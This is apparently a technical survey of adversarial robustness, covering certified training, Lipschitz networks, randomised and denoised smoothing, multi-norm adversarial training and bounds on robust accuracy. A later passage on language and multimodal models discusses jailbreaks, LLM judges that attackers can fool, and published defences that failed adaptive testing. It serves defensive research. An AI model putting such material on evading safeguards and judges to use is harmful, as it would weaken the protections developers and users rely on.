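A small α is enough. When Melis and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 towards 0.0005 on a reduced version of ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed limit on the worst case, but the proofs are still valid because a separate verifier produces them after training.

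In their own version, the adversarial part of the loss compares the network's output on an attacked image with an adversarially trained teacher's output on the original. This version reached 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, the best results for networks built from ReLUs. Training with IBP alone gives 55.99% and 35.28%. The more elaborate methods have gained about nine points over IBP alone at 2/255, but only about half a point at 8/255, the usual limit.

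Tighter bounds improve verification but make training worse. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

### Networks with a limited rate of change

Designers can also build a network whose output cannot change quickly anywhere. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Ld. The top class loses its lead M over the runner-up fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, which adds a factor of √2. No change shorter than

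$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can therefore alter the answer. If "cat" scores 0.9, "dog" scores 0.3 and L is 1, the radius R is 0.42.

Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the network, but it is often far too large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, even though the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. The product is much tighter if the layers preserve distances, as orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) do. An ordinary weight update destroys this property, and the methods for restoring it took so much computation that most such networks stayed small.

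Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at each update. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with a step that shifts some features sideways by one position. These changes let them train networks with up to two billion weights.

A constant of 1 is of little use by itself. If training ignores the lead, the certificates are correct but their radii are close to zero, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of these networks. The loss therefore has to reward a large lead as well as a correct answer.

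The best CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues has 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255 (0.14), 68.6% for 72/255 and 55.8% for 108/255 (0.42). Certifying an input takes a single run of the network. Accuracy is lower on ImageNet, where one model has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a length of 0.14, and another, trained for larger changes, has 22.4% certified accuracy at a length of 1. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a length of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

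### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which answers with the class that f gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η changes every colour value independently, with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every change with a Euclidean length below

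$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73.

With two classes, the proof goes as follows:

1. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the attacker's change δ moves the whole cloud. The smoothed classifier changes its answer only if class A's share of the cloud falls to half or less.
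2. All that is known about f is that it gives class A to a share p_A of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that fit this description, the one that loses the most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with class A on the side that the cloud is leaving.
3. For that classifier, class A's share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
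4. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for f too. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the general formula gives the same radius.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall in that class. Using new copies keeps the guess from biasing the count.
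3. From this count, compute a lower limit for p_A that is correct with 99.9% probability.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the lower limit for p_A. Otherwise abstain.

To cover the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified radius must be √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. With σ = 0.5, certifying this radius requires Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 1.74/0.5 ≈ 3.48, so p_A must be about 0.9998. The base classifier may therefore mislabel only about one noisy copy in 4,000, even though the noise has a standard deviation of 127 on the 0–255 scale.

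Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n), so the maximum radius is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and 3.2σ for 10,000. With σ = 0.5, 10,000 copies can't certify a radius above 1.6, which is too small to cover 8/255. Covering it would take at least about 27,000 copies, all with the same label.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes classification harder. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this for one CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 noisy copies per image. With σ = 0.25, its accuracy without an attack was 86.61%, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 0%. With σ = 1, the two accuracies were 47.98% and 19.34%. To address this, they add a second smoothed network that chooses σ for each image. The guarantee still holds if the chosen σ provably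 stays the same throughout the certified radius.

### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier f, so f can be the denoiser and the classifier together.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. They matched its noise level to σ by picking the step at which

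$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where α is the same factor as in DiffPure, and scaled the noisy image by √α. The model then estimated the clean image in a single step. This was faster than removing the noise gradually, and also more accurate, probably because each further step adds fresh noise and destroys information. On ImageNet, 71.1% of images had a certified correct answer at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

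DiffPure classifies a single purified image and has no proof of robustness, so better attacks could lower its measured accuracy. Denoised smoothing takes a vote over thousands of denoised copies of the image. Except for a small chance of sampling error, no attack can lower its certified accuracy.

The denoiser can estimate the noise incorrectly and produce an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that made the denoised image especially misleading and trained the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet they report certified accuracies of 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at a radius of 1, but they tested only 100 images.

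### Certified and attacked accuracy compared

One network on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a proof of robustness for some of the test images. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64% and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. Of the 10,000 test images, it gets 5,527 wrong without an attack and another 1,209 wrong under AutoAttack. The proof covers 3,224, which leaves only 40 undecided. A tighter proof could therefore raise certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and any larger gain would need a better classifier.

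The table gives recent results for limits on how much each colour value can change. The smoothing results are for Euclidean radii of 0.5 and 1.75, which cover changing every value by 2/255 (length 0.43) and 8/255 (length 1.74).

| Limit | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP with a teacher, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | Denoised smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 91.2% | at least 65.5% |
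| 8/255 | IBP with a teacher, Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| 8/255 | Dual smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 70.53% | at least 8.83% |

SortNet is a Lipschitz network that limits the rate of change relative to the largest change in any colour value, so it avoids the conversion to Euclidean length. Its 40.39% is about 33 points below the best plain network on the leaderboard, which has 73.71% under AutoAttack, and about 35 below the transformer of Wu and colleagues. At 2/255 the gap is smaller, but at least 13 points, because a classifier cited by Tramèr has about 79% robust accuracy at twice that limit. These comparisons are between different networks, so they don't give lower and upper bounds on any one network's robustness.

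Most of the gap at 8/255 comes from differences between the classifiers. The teacher that Melis and colleagues trained has 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 32 points less than the leaderboard's best plain network, which is far larger and had far more training data. Certified training lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by another 5.3 points, to 36.69%, and clean accuracy by almost 20 points. The resulting network's certified accuracy is less than one point below its accuracy under AutoAttack.

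For Euclidean limits on CIFAR-10, the strongest results with published figures here come from Lipschitz networks and denoised smoothing.

| Euclidean limit | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| 0.25 | 79.3% | 91.2% | Carlini and colleagues |
| 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 91.2% | Carlini and colleagues |
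| 0.75 | 54.6% | 75.2% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is about 12 percentage points below its clean accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.25, and about 26 points below at 0.5. For the inputs that make up this gap, the proof does not establish whether an attack within the limit could succeed.

The last row is the least certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 500 images, so the margin of error is about four points either way. They also reran the earlier method of Carlini and colleagues and got 42.8% at a radius of 1, compared with 35.5% in the original paper, so part of their lead may come from the set-up. The other rows may not be the best results either. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports substantial gains from using the diffusion model itself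 as the classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports beating the methods in an established benchmark at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and running 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based methods.

### Barriers to larger guarantees

Interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper, and training that keeps them tight lowers clean accuracy. Better verifiers would certify few additional images at 8/255, because the proofs already cover almost every image that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Progress there depends on training larger and more accurate networks while keeping the bounds tight.

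Smoothing scales to large networks but has a problem with dimension. Cohen and colleagues proved that the formula for R is the best possible: for any longer change, some base classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer. The guarantee therefore covers a Euclidean ball and nothing more. To cover changes of ε in each of d colour values, the ball needs a radius of

$$R = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

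A ball of that size also contains many changes that the threat model forbids. For CIFAR-10, the radius of 1.74 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, so the classifier has to withstand that change too.

An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a limit of 4/255 on the change to each value corresponds to a radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies per image would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A radius of 1.5, which is large by current standards, doesn't quite cover a change of one brightness step (1/255) in every value.

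Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures also tolerate more noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels makes the required radius four times as large, but averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels also cuts the noise to a quarter. So higher resolution doesn't necessarily make the problem worse, but the ball still doesn't match the changes the attacker can make.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other limits. But according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting Euclidean guarantees can match the state of the art for limits on each colour value. The proof that R is optimal applies only to certificates that use nothing but the class probabilities under the noise, as *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes, so a method that measures more about the base classifier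 could certify more.

### Running cost

Smoothing is general, but it takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. *RRISE* (2026), which tries to predict the radius from fewer samples, puts the time needed to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Carlini and colleagues can process 825 small images per second, so 100,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image take about two minutes. Sun and colleagues' method takes 22.6 seconds per image with 10,000 copies, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

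Predicting an image's class takes fewer noisy copies of the image than certifying a radius around it. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction but abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### What a certificate leaves out

An attacker can make the system abstain even within the certified radius. The theorem guarantees that the correct class stays the most likely within that radius, but near the edge its probability may be barely above one half. A limited sample then can't distinguish it from the runner-up, so the system gives no answer. Anyone who needs an answer on every attacked image has to certify a smaller radius, within which the lead stays large enough for the sample to detect.

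Smoothing certificates can also be wrong. With the usual settings, each has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius, which allows about ten errors in 10,000 images. Certificates for Lipschitz networks have no sampling error, but the usual proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this difference.

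A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the extreme example of a classifier that always predicts the same class, so its certificate is valid at every radius. On CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy would be 10%, more than the 8.83% that dual smoothing achieves at a radius of 1.75. Certified accuracy therefore means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it. A certificate also covers only the perturbations in its proof, so one for small pixel changes guarantees nothing if the attacker rotates the image or covers part of it with a sticker.

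## Attacks outside the set a defence was built for

Adversarial training, like a robustness certificate, protects a model mainly against perturbations in the set its designers chose. Networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel's colour values often fail when an attacker rotates, warps or partly covers the image.

### Accuracy under unfamiliar changes

Researchers measure this by training a network against one kind of change and attacking it with another. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks trained against changes of at most 8/255 to each colour value, except the network in the second row, where the limit was 4/255. The results come from *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021), *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), and *Adapting to Evolving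 Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025).

| Change the attacker may make | Accuracy within the trained limit | Accuracy under the new change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large changes, adding up to at most 12 | 65.6% | 8.1% | Croce and Hein |
| Rotation by up to 30° and a shift of up to 3 pixels | 71.0% | about 9% | Tramèr and Boneh |
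| Slight local bending | 51.0% | 6.3% | Dai and colleagues |
| A patch of 5 × 5 pixels | about 52% | 21.6% | Croce and Hein |
| Artificial snow | 51.0% | 36.8% | Dai and colleagues |
| Recolouring | 51.0% | 56.3% | Dai and colleagues |
| Striped texture | 51.0% | 68.9% | Dai and colleagues |

The four rows from Dai and colleagues are all for one network, which classifies 85.5% of unaltered images correctly. Bending, which moves each pixel a short distance along with its neighbours, defeats this network almost completely. Recolouring and striped texture also lower its accuracy, but less than the changes it trained on do.

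The order of the rows depends on how large a change of each type the researchers allowed, and rotations, patches and colour shifts have no common unit of size. Two networks of the same design, both trained at 8/255, kept 54.0% and 5.1% accuracy in different studies under attacks on the image's JPEG-compressed form, probably because the studies set different limits on the size of the change.

Perceptual distance has been proposed as a common unit. It compares two images by the features a trained network extracts from them, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. A network trained against attacks within a perceptual limit ought to resist many kinds of change at once. Croce and Hein found that such a network kept 31.1% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 50.9% for a network of the same design trained for that limit. When the attacker could choose among eight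 unfamiliar attacks, including patches, snow and fog, the perceptually trained network kept 8.0% accuracy, compared with 2.0% for a network trained only at 8/255.

The last two figures are union accuracies, which, as in AutoAttack, count an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack on the list. If a network has 60% accuracy against one attack and 50% against another, its union accuracy can be anything from 10% to 50%, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same images. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) uses the same reasoning to bound the union accuracy of certified networks. For the network in the last rows of the table, Dai and colleagues report an average accuracy of 48.7% over twelve kinds of attack and a union accuracy of 1.3%.

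### Two norms in 3,072 dimensions

In the first row of the table, the sizes of all the changes can add up to at most 12, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. This sum is known as the ℓ1 norm. If an attacker changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the changes add up to 96.4, eight times the ℓ1 limit. Even a random change within the 8/255 limit adds up to about 48. Under the ℓ1 limit, an attacker can change twelve values from 0 to 1, and each of those changes is 32 times larger than 8/255. Some changes are in both sets, such as changes of 8/255 to at most 382 values, but the most harmful changes in each set are far outside the other.

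A linear classifier shows why protection against many small changes can weaken protection against a few large ones, and vice versa. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, with weights of about 0.05, changing every value by 8/255 shifted the score by 4.8. An attacker limited to a total change of 12 does best by changing the values with the largest weights, but if all the weights are equal, this shifts the score by only 0.6. If the classifier instead concentrates its weight on ten values, each with a weight of size 1, and ignores the rest, changing every value by 8/255 shifts the score by only 0.3, but the attacker with a total limit of 12 can shift it by up to 10.

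Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some cases no classifier of any kind can resist both. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Many faint features each follow a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A short argument gives the result:

1. Take inputs with label +1 and lower every faint feature by 2η. The faint features now have mean −η, as they would for label −1, and x₀ is still +1 with probability p₀.
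2. Take inputs with label −1 and reverse the sign of x₀, which is a change of 2 to a single feature. Now x₀ is +1 with probability p₀, and the faint features have mean −η.
3. The altered inputs from both classes have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier that gets more of one group right must get more of the other wrong.
4. The same holds with the labels swapped. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is therefore wrong at least half the time, no better than guessing.

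Rotations and shifts cause a similar conflict. If the features form a grid, the attacker can move the strong feature and hide it among the faint ones. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction gives the attacker 49 positions. The guaranteed error rate approaches one half as the number of positions grows.

Photographs are less extreme than this model, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that it proves adversarial examples are inevitable. On CIFAR-10, they trained separate networks against the two norms, limiting the change to 4/255 for each value and 7.8 in total. The networks were 71.0% and 66.2% accurate against the attacks they were trained on. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could have a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The best network trained on both reached 61.1%. Its average accuracy over the two attacks was only three points higher, at 64.1%, so it mostly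 classified the same images correctly under both.

Euclidean length lies between the two norms, and protection against the extremes partly covers it. For a linear classifier, robustness to both implies robustness to any change with a Euclidean length of up to about

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty} = \sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \approx 0.61$$

where ε₁ is the limit on the total and ε_∞ the limit on each value. This is above the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5. Croce and Hein found that the rule held approximately for deep networks too, which lets a designer skip the Euclidean attack during training.

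### Training against several sets at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of attack. Tramèr and Boneh introduced two ways of doing this for perturbation sets S₁ to Sₙ. One trains on the most harmful attack for each image, and the other on the average over all the attacks:

$$L_{\text{max}} = \max_{k}\,\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

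Both methods need a separate attack on each image for each set, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of sets. Later methods reduce it by choosing one attack per batch. Croce and Hein's extreme-norm training chooses between an attack that limits the change to each value and one that limits the total change, in proportion to their recent error rates. If those rates are 40% and 60%, it uses the second attack for 60% of the batches.

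The table gives their results for a 28-layer WideResNet. Union accuracy covers three limits on the perturbation: 8/255 per value, a Euclidean length of 0.5 and a total absolute change of 12.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Union accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 82.6% | 52.0% | 9.1% | 922 |
| Average over three norms | 82.5% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 2,771 |
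| Maximum over three norms | 79.9% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 2,479 |
| One random norm per batch | 80.5% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 925 |
| Extreme norms | 79.9% | 46.6% | 46.4% | 921 |

Training on the maximum gives the highest union accuracy but takes more than two and a half times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Extreme-norm training comes within a point of that accuracy and takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training. All the methods lose between 3.6 and 6.6 points of accuracy at 8/255.

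Existing networks can also gain this wider protection with little extra training. Croce and Hein took the large network in the first row of the earlier table, which had 65.6% accuracy at 8/255 but a union accuracy of 8.1%. Three more epochs of extreme-norm training raised its union accuracy to 51.2% and lowered its accuracy at 8/255 to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised a vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%.

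*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised the best union accuracies to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. For images that the network classifies correctly under one attack, the method penalises differences between its outputs under that attack and under another. This keeps the network from losing robustness to the first attack while it gains robustness to the second. In 2026, Jin and colleagues added their penalty on correlated weights to this method and reported the best union accuracy for a small network at two combinations of limits.

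These gains cover only a few norms. Training against more kinds of attack takes more computation, and *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that methods are computationally heavy when they compute gradients for every attack at each step. Protection against each kind separately may also fail against mixtures. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network to resist either small pixel changes or rotations and shifts, with a union accuracy of 65.7%. When the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, accuracy dropped to 56.0%. Mixing pixel changes measured by two different norms did less damage, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

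### Adapting to new attacks

Since nobody can list all future attacks, Dai and colleagues studied how to update a network when a new attack appears. They first trained against changes of limited Euclidean length, then added bending, changes within the 8/255 limit and recolouring, one after another.

Training only on the newest attack makes the network forget the earlier ones. After ten epochs of training against bending, accuracy under the original Euclidean attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores h:

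$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in C(x)} \lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert_2$$

Here C(x) is the set of allowed alterations and x′ is an attacked image. The penalty follows from a proven bound, which limits the difference between a network's losses under two attacks by how far both attacks can move its scores. With the penalty, accuracy under the Euclidean attack fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

The next table compares the full sequence of updates, which used the penalty and selected among the known attacks by their error rates, with training on all four attacks from the start.

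| Training | Union accuracy, four attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, from scratch | 37.4% | 61.1 hours |
| Average, from scratch | 30.4% | 51.6 hours |
| One random attack per batch, from scratch | 30.8% | 13.2 hours |
| Initial training and three updates | 34.9% | 26.9 hours |

Initial training took 17.2 hours and each update took about three, so a defender could respond to a new attack within a day. Training on the maximum still gave better protection, and training from scratch generally beat the updates on CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet. An update also helps only after somebody has discovered the attack.

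### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a public ranking, is the broadest comparison of defences under many attacks. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. Three types limited the change to the image in different norms, one limited its perceptual distance from the original, one recoloured the image, two bent it, and two altered its JPEG form. None of the models had trained on all nine types.

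Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the ranking compares each model with a small network trained specifically against the attack in question:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the model under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the specialised network under the attack}}$$

If the specialised network is 60% accurate under an attack and the model is 30% accurate, the model scores 50. The highest average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was only 3.30. Because the specialised network can't be more than 100% accurate, a score of 3.30 means the model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under at least one attack. Under its worst attack, each of the 16 models was less accurate than the 10% expected from guessing.

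The test is severe because it allows changes of up to about 25/255 to each colour value, three times the limit the models trained for. The models therefore fail partly because the changes are larger, not only because they are of unfamiliar kinds. Dividing by a specialised network's accuracy only partly corrects for this, since that network trained at the larger size. But the union accuracy of 1.3% from 2025 was measured at 8/255, without this increase. The ranking is also lenient in one way, because it uses the single worst attack for the whole test set instead of the worst one for each image.

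Methods that improve robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255 did not reliably help against attacks a defence wasn't built for. In separate experiments with networks trained on perceptual attacks, adding a million synthetic images raised the average score to 69.14 but left the worst-case score about the same. Networks with 18 or 34 layers generally did better than those with 50 or 101. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became more vulnerable to one kind of bending. The three models with the best worst-case scores had clean accuracy of only about 72%.

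### Defences against attacks they never saw

Training on several norms gives some protection against kinds of change not covered in training. In Croce and Hein's test with eight attacks not used in training, extreme-norm training had a union accuracy of 15.9%, compared with 2.0% for training at 8/255 alone. Jiang and Singh report 26.1%, but they used a different set of attacks, so their figure is not comparable with Croce and Hein's.

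A penalty on score changes also helps, even when training includes just one kind of attack. Dai and colleagues trained a network against Euclidean changes only, then tested it against those, changes within the 8/255 limit, bending and recolouring. The penalty raised union accuracy from 1.2% to 31.3%. Against twelve kinds of attack, the best version of the penalty, which penalised score changes under random noise, raised union accuracy only from 1.3% to 8.4% and lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 51.0% to 40.6%.

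*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained a detector on images from FGSM and PGD, and it then recognised images from four other attacks with 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy. This shows that it can handle unfamiliar attack algorithms, which is weaker than handling unfamiliar kinds of change to an image. The images were made to fool only an ordinary classifier, and earlier detectors with similar scores failed once attackers targeted the detector as well. Up to 11% of the new detector's alarms were false.

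None of these methods holds up against a broad range of unfamiliar attacks. In a 2026 review, Talluri still ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks as the most important gap in the field, and reports that leading models' worst-case robustness is 23.5 points below their average.

### Language and multimodal models

Researchers can write down a set of image changes that mostly preserve the label, but text has no such set. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", while a complete rewording can keep the meaning, so a limit on the number of changed characters doesn't separate edits that preserve meaning from edits that change it.

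Protection against one kind of edit also transfers poorly to some others. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise spam messages with extra characters inserted. The model was within 2.3 points of a fully trained version on five related kinds of edit it had not seen, and within 4.0 points on reordered text, but it was 19.8 points behind on messages with look-alike characters.

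Chatbots raise a further problem because an attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of an original input. In an image attack, answering "dog" is an error only if the picture shows something else. A jailbreak is any input that makes a language model produce content its developers want it to refuse, and it can look like anything. In *Position*, first released in 2025 and published at ICML in 2026, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that this difference makes the problem harder in three ways.

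Attacks that make a language model produce harmful output are hard to define, because "harmful" has no formal definition and researchers usually place no limit on the input. Some also let the attacker retrain the model. Retraining would be pointless to study with an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers.

The problem is harder to solve for text because text consists of discrete symbols, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps as PGD does. This also leaves defenders without a reliable way to find the worst case for training and testing. When the paper appeared, human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. That may not last, because AI agents are quickly getting better at writing attacks.

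The third difficulty is evaluation. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but such judges make mistakes and attackers can fool them. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence then gets a near-perfect score. A model that refuses every request is also safe by this measure, so a test must also measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Many leading models change without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

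Rando and colleagues consider several objections, one of which is that the field has finally turned from an artificial problem to the real one, and that real security was always this difficult. They accept that showing a real vulnerability is valuable even without exact definitions, but argue that researchers who can't make progress on small, well-defined problems have little hope of solving the larger ones.

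Knowledge that a language model is supposed to withhold can take many forms, and an attacker may be able to assemble it from answers that each look harmless. This complicates another objection, that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images robustly because a language model only has to avoid certain content altogether, while an image classifier has to label some pictures "cat" and not others.

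Companies can also surround a model with filters and monitoring, which may make failures rare enough even without a guarantee. The paper agrees that this protects users, but warns that complex, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, so serious weaknesses can go unnoticed.

The most direct objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that models have improved against typical attacks but hardly at all against the worst ones. This reply is only partly convincing, because evaluations too unreliable to show progress are also weak evidence that there has been none. Careful tests do favour their view, though. In October 2025, twelve published defences for language models failed under adaptive testing.

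The available defences mostly adapt ideas from image classification. Developers train language models on attacks that have already succeeded, so the training leaves out attacks nobody has found yet. Some researchers instead apply small adversarial changes to the numbers inside the model, which can be optimised with gradients in a way that text cannot. This restores a well-defined perturbation set, but nobody knows how well that set matches the texts an attacker could write. According to *Position*, the original tests of some defences for language models overstated their robustness.

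Adversarial training can be applied more directly to multimodal models, which read pictures as well as text. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained CLIP, a widely used image encoder, to give attacked images nearly the same internal representation as the originals. Multimodal models can use the new encoder without further training, and it makes them more resistant to small pixel changes. As in image classification, the defence only covers the kind of image changes used in training, and it does not protect against attacks in the text.

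Extra reasoning time can serve as a defence without specifying a perturbation set. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that many attacks succeeded less often when a reasoning model used more computation before answering. This trend was measured under particular attacks, so, like robust accuracy under PGD, it gives no lower bound on robustness.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that they use narrow, formal problems for the latter. One such problem for language models could limit the attacker to adding a fixed number of words before a request. This would exclude most real attacks, as the 8/255 limit does for images, but it would let researchers compare defences on equal terms.

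## How high robust accuracy could go

The most robust plain network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 73.71% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255, and Wu and colleagues' transformer has 74.97%. Even an ideal defence would score below 100% if classes overlap within that limit or if allowed changes alter what some pictures show. Distances between the images show no overlap at 8/255, but tests with people suggest that the highest attainable score is closer to 90%.

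### The best classifier the data permit

Two images of different classes conflict if their perturbation sets share an image, because no classifier can give that image both labels. With a limit of ε on the change to each colour value, two images conflict exactly when none of their colour values differ by more than 2ε. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal used this fact in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) to compute the lowest error any classifier can have under attack.

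Suppose each image is a single brightness value and ε is 0.05, so a cat and a dog conflict if they are at most 0.10 apart. The cats are at 0.10, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.46, and the dogs are at 0.50, 0.54, 0.70 and 0.90.

1. Three pairs conflict: 0.42 with 0.50, 0.46 with 0.50, and 0.46 with 0.54.
2. Some of these pairs share an image, and one error can settle several conflicts. The bound therefore counts the largest number of conflicting pairs that have no image in common. Here it is two: 0.42 with 0.50, and 0.46 with 0.54.
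3. Every classifier gets at least one image in each of these pairs wrong under attack, so it fails on at least two of the eight images, or 25%.
4. A classifier that answers "cat" below 0.48 achieves this. It labels all eight images correctly without an attack and loses only the cat at 0.46 and the dog at 0.50 under attack.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. In this case, moving a cat onto a dog is free if the two conflict and costs 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost, the lowest possible error for two equally common classes is

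$$\text{error} = \frac{1 - C}{2}$$

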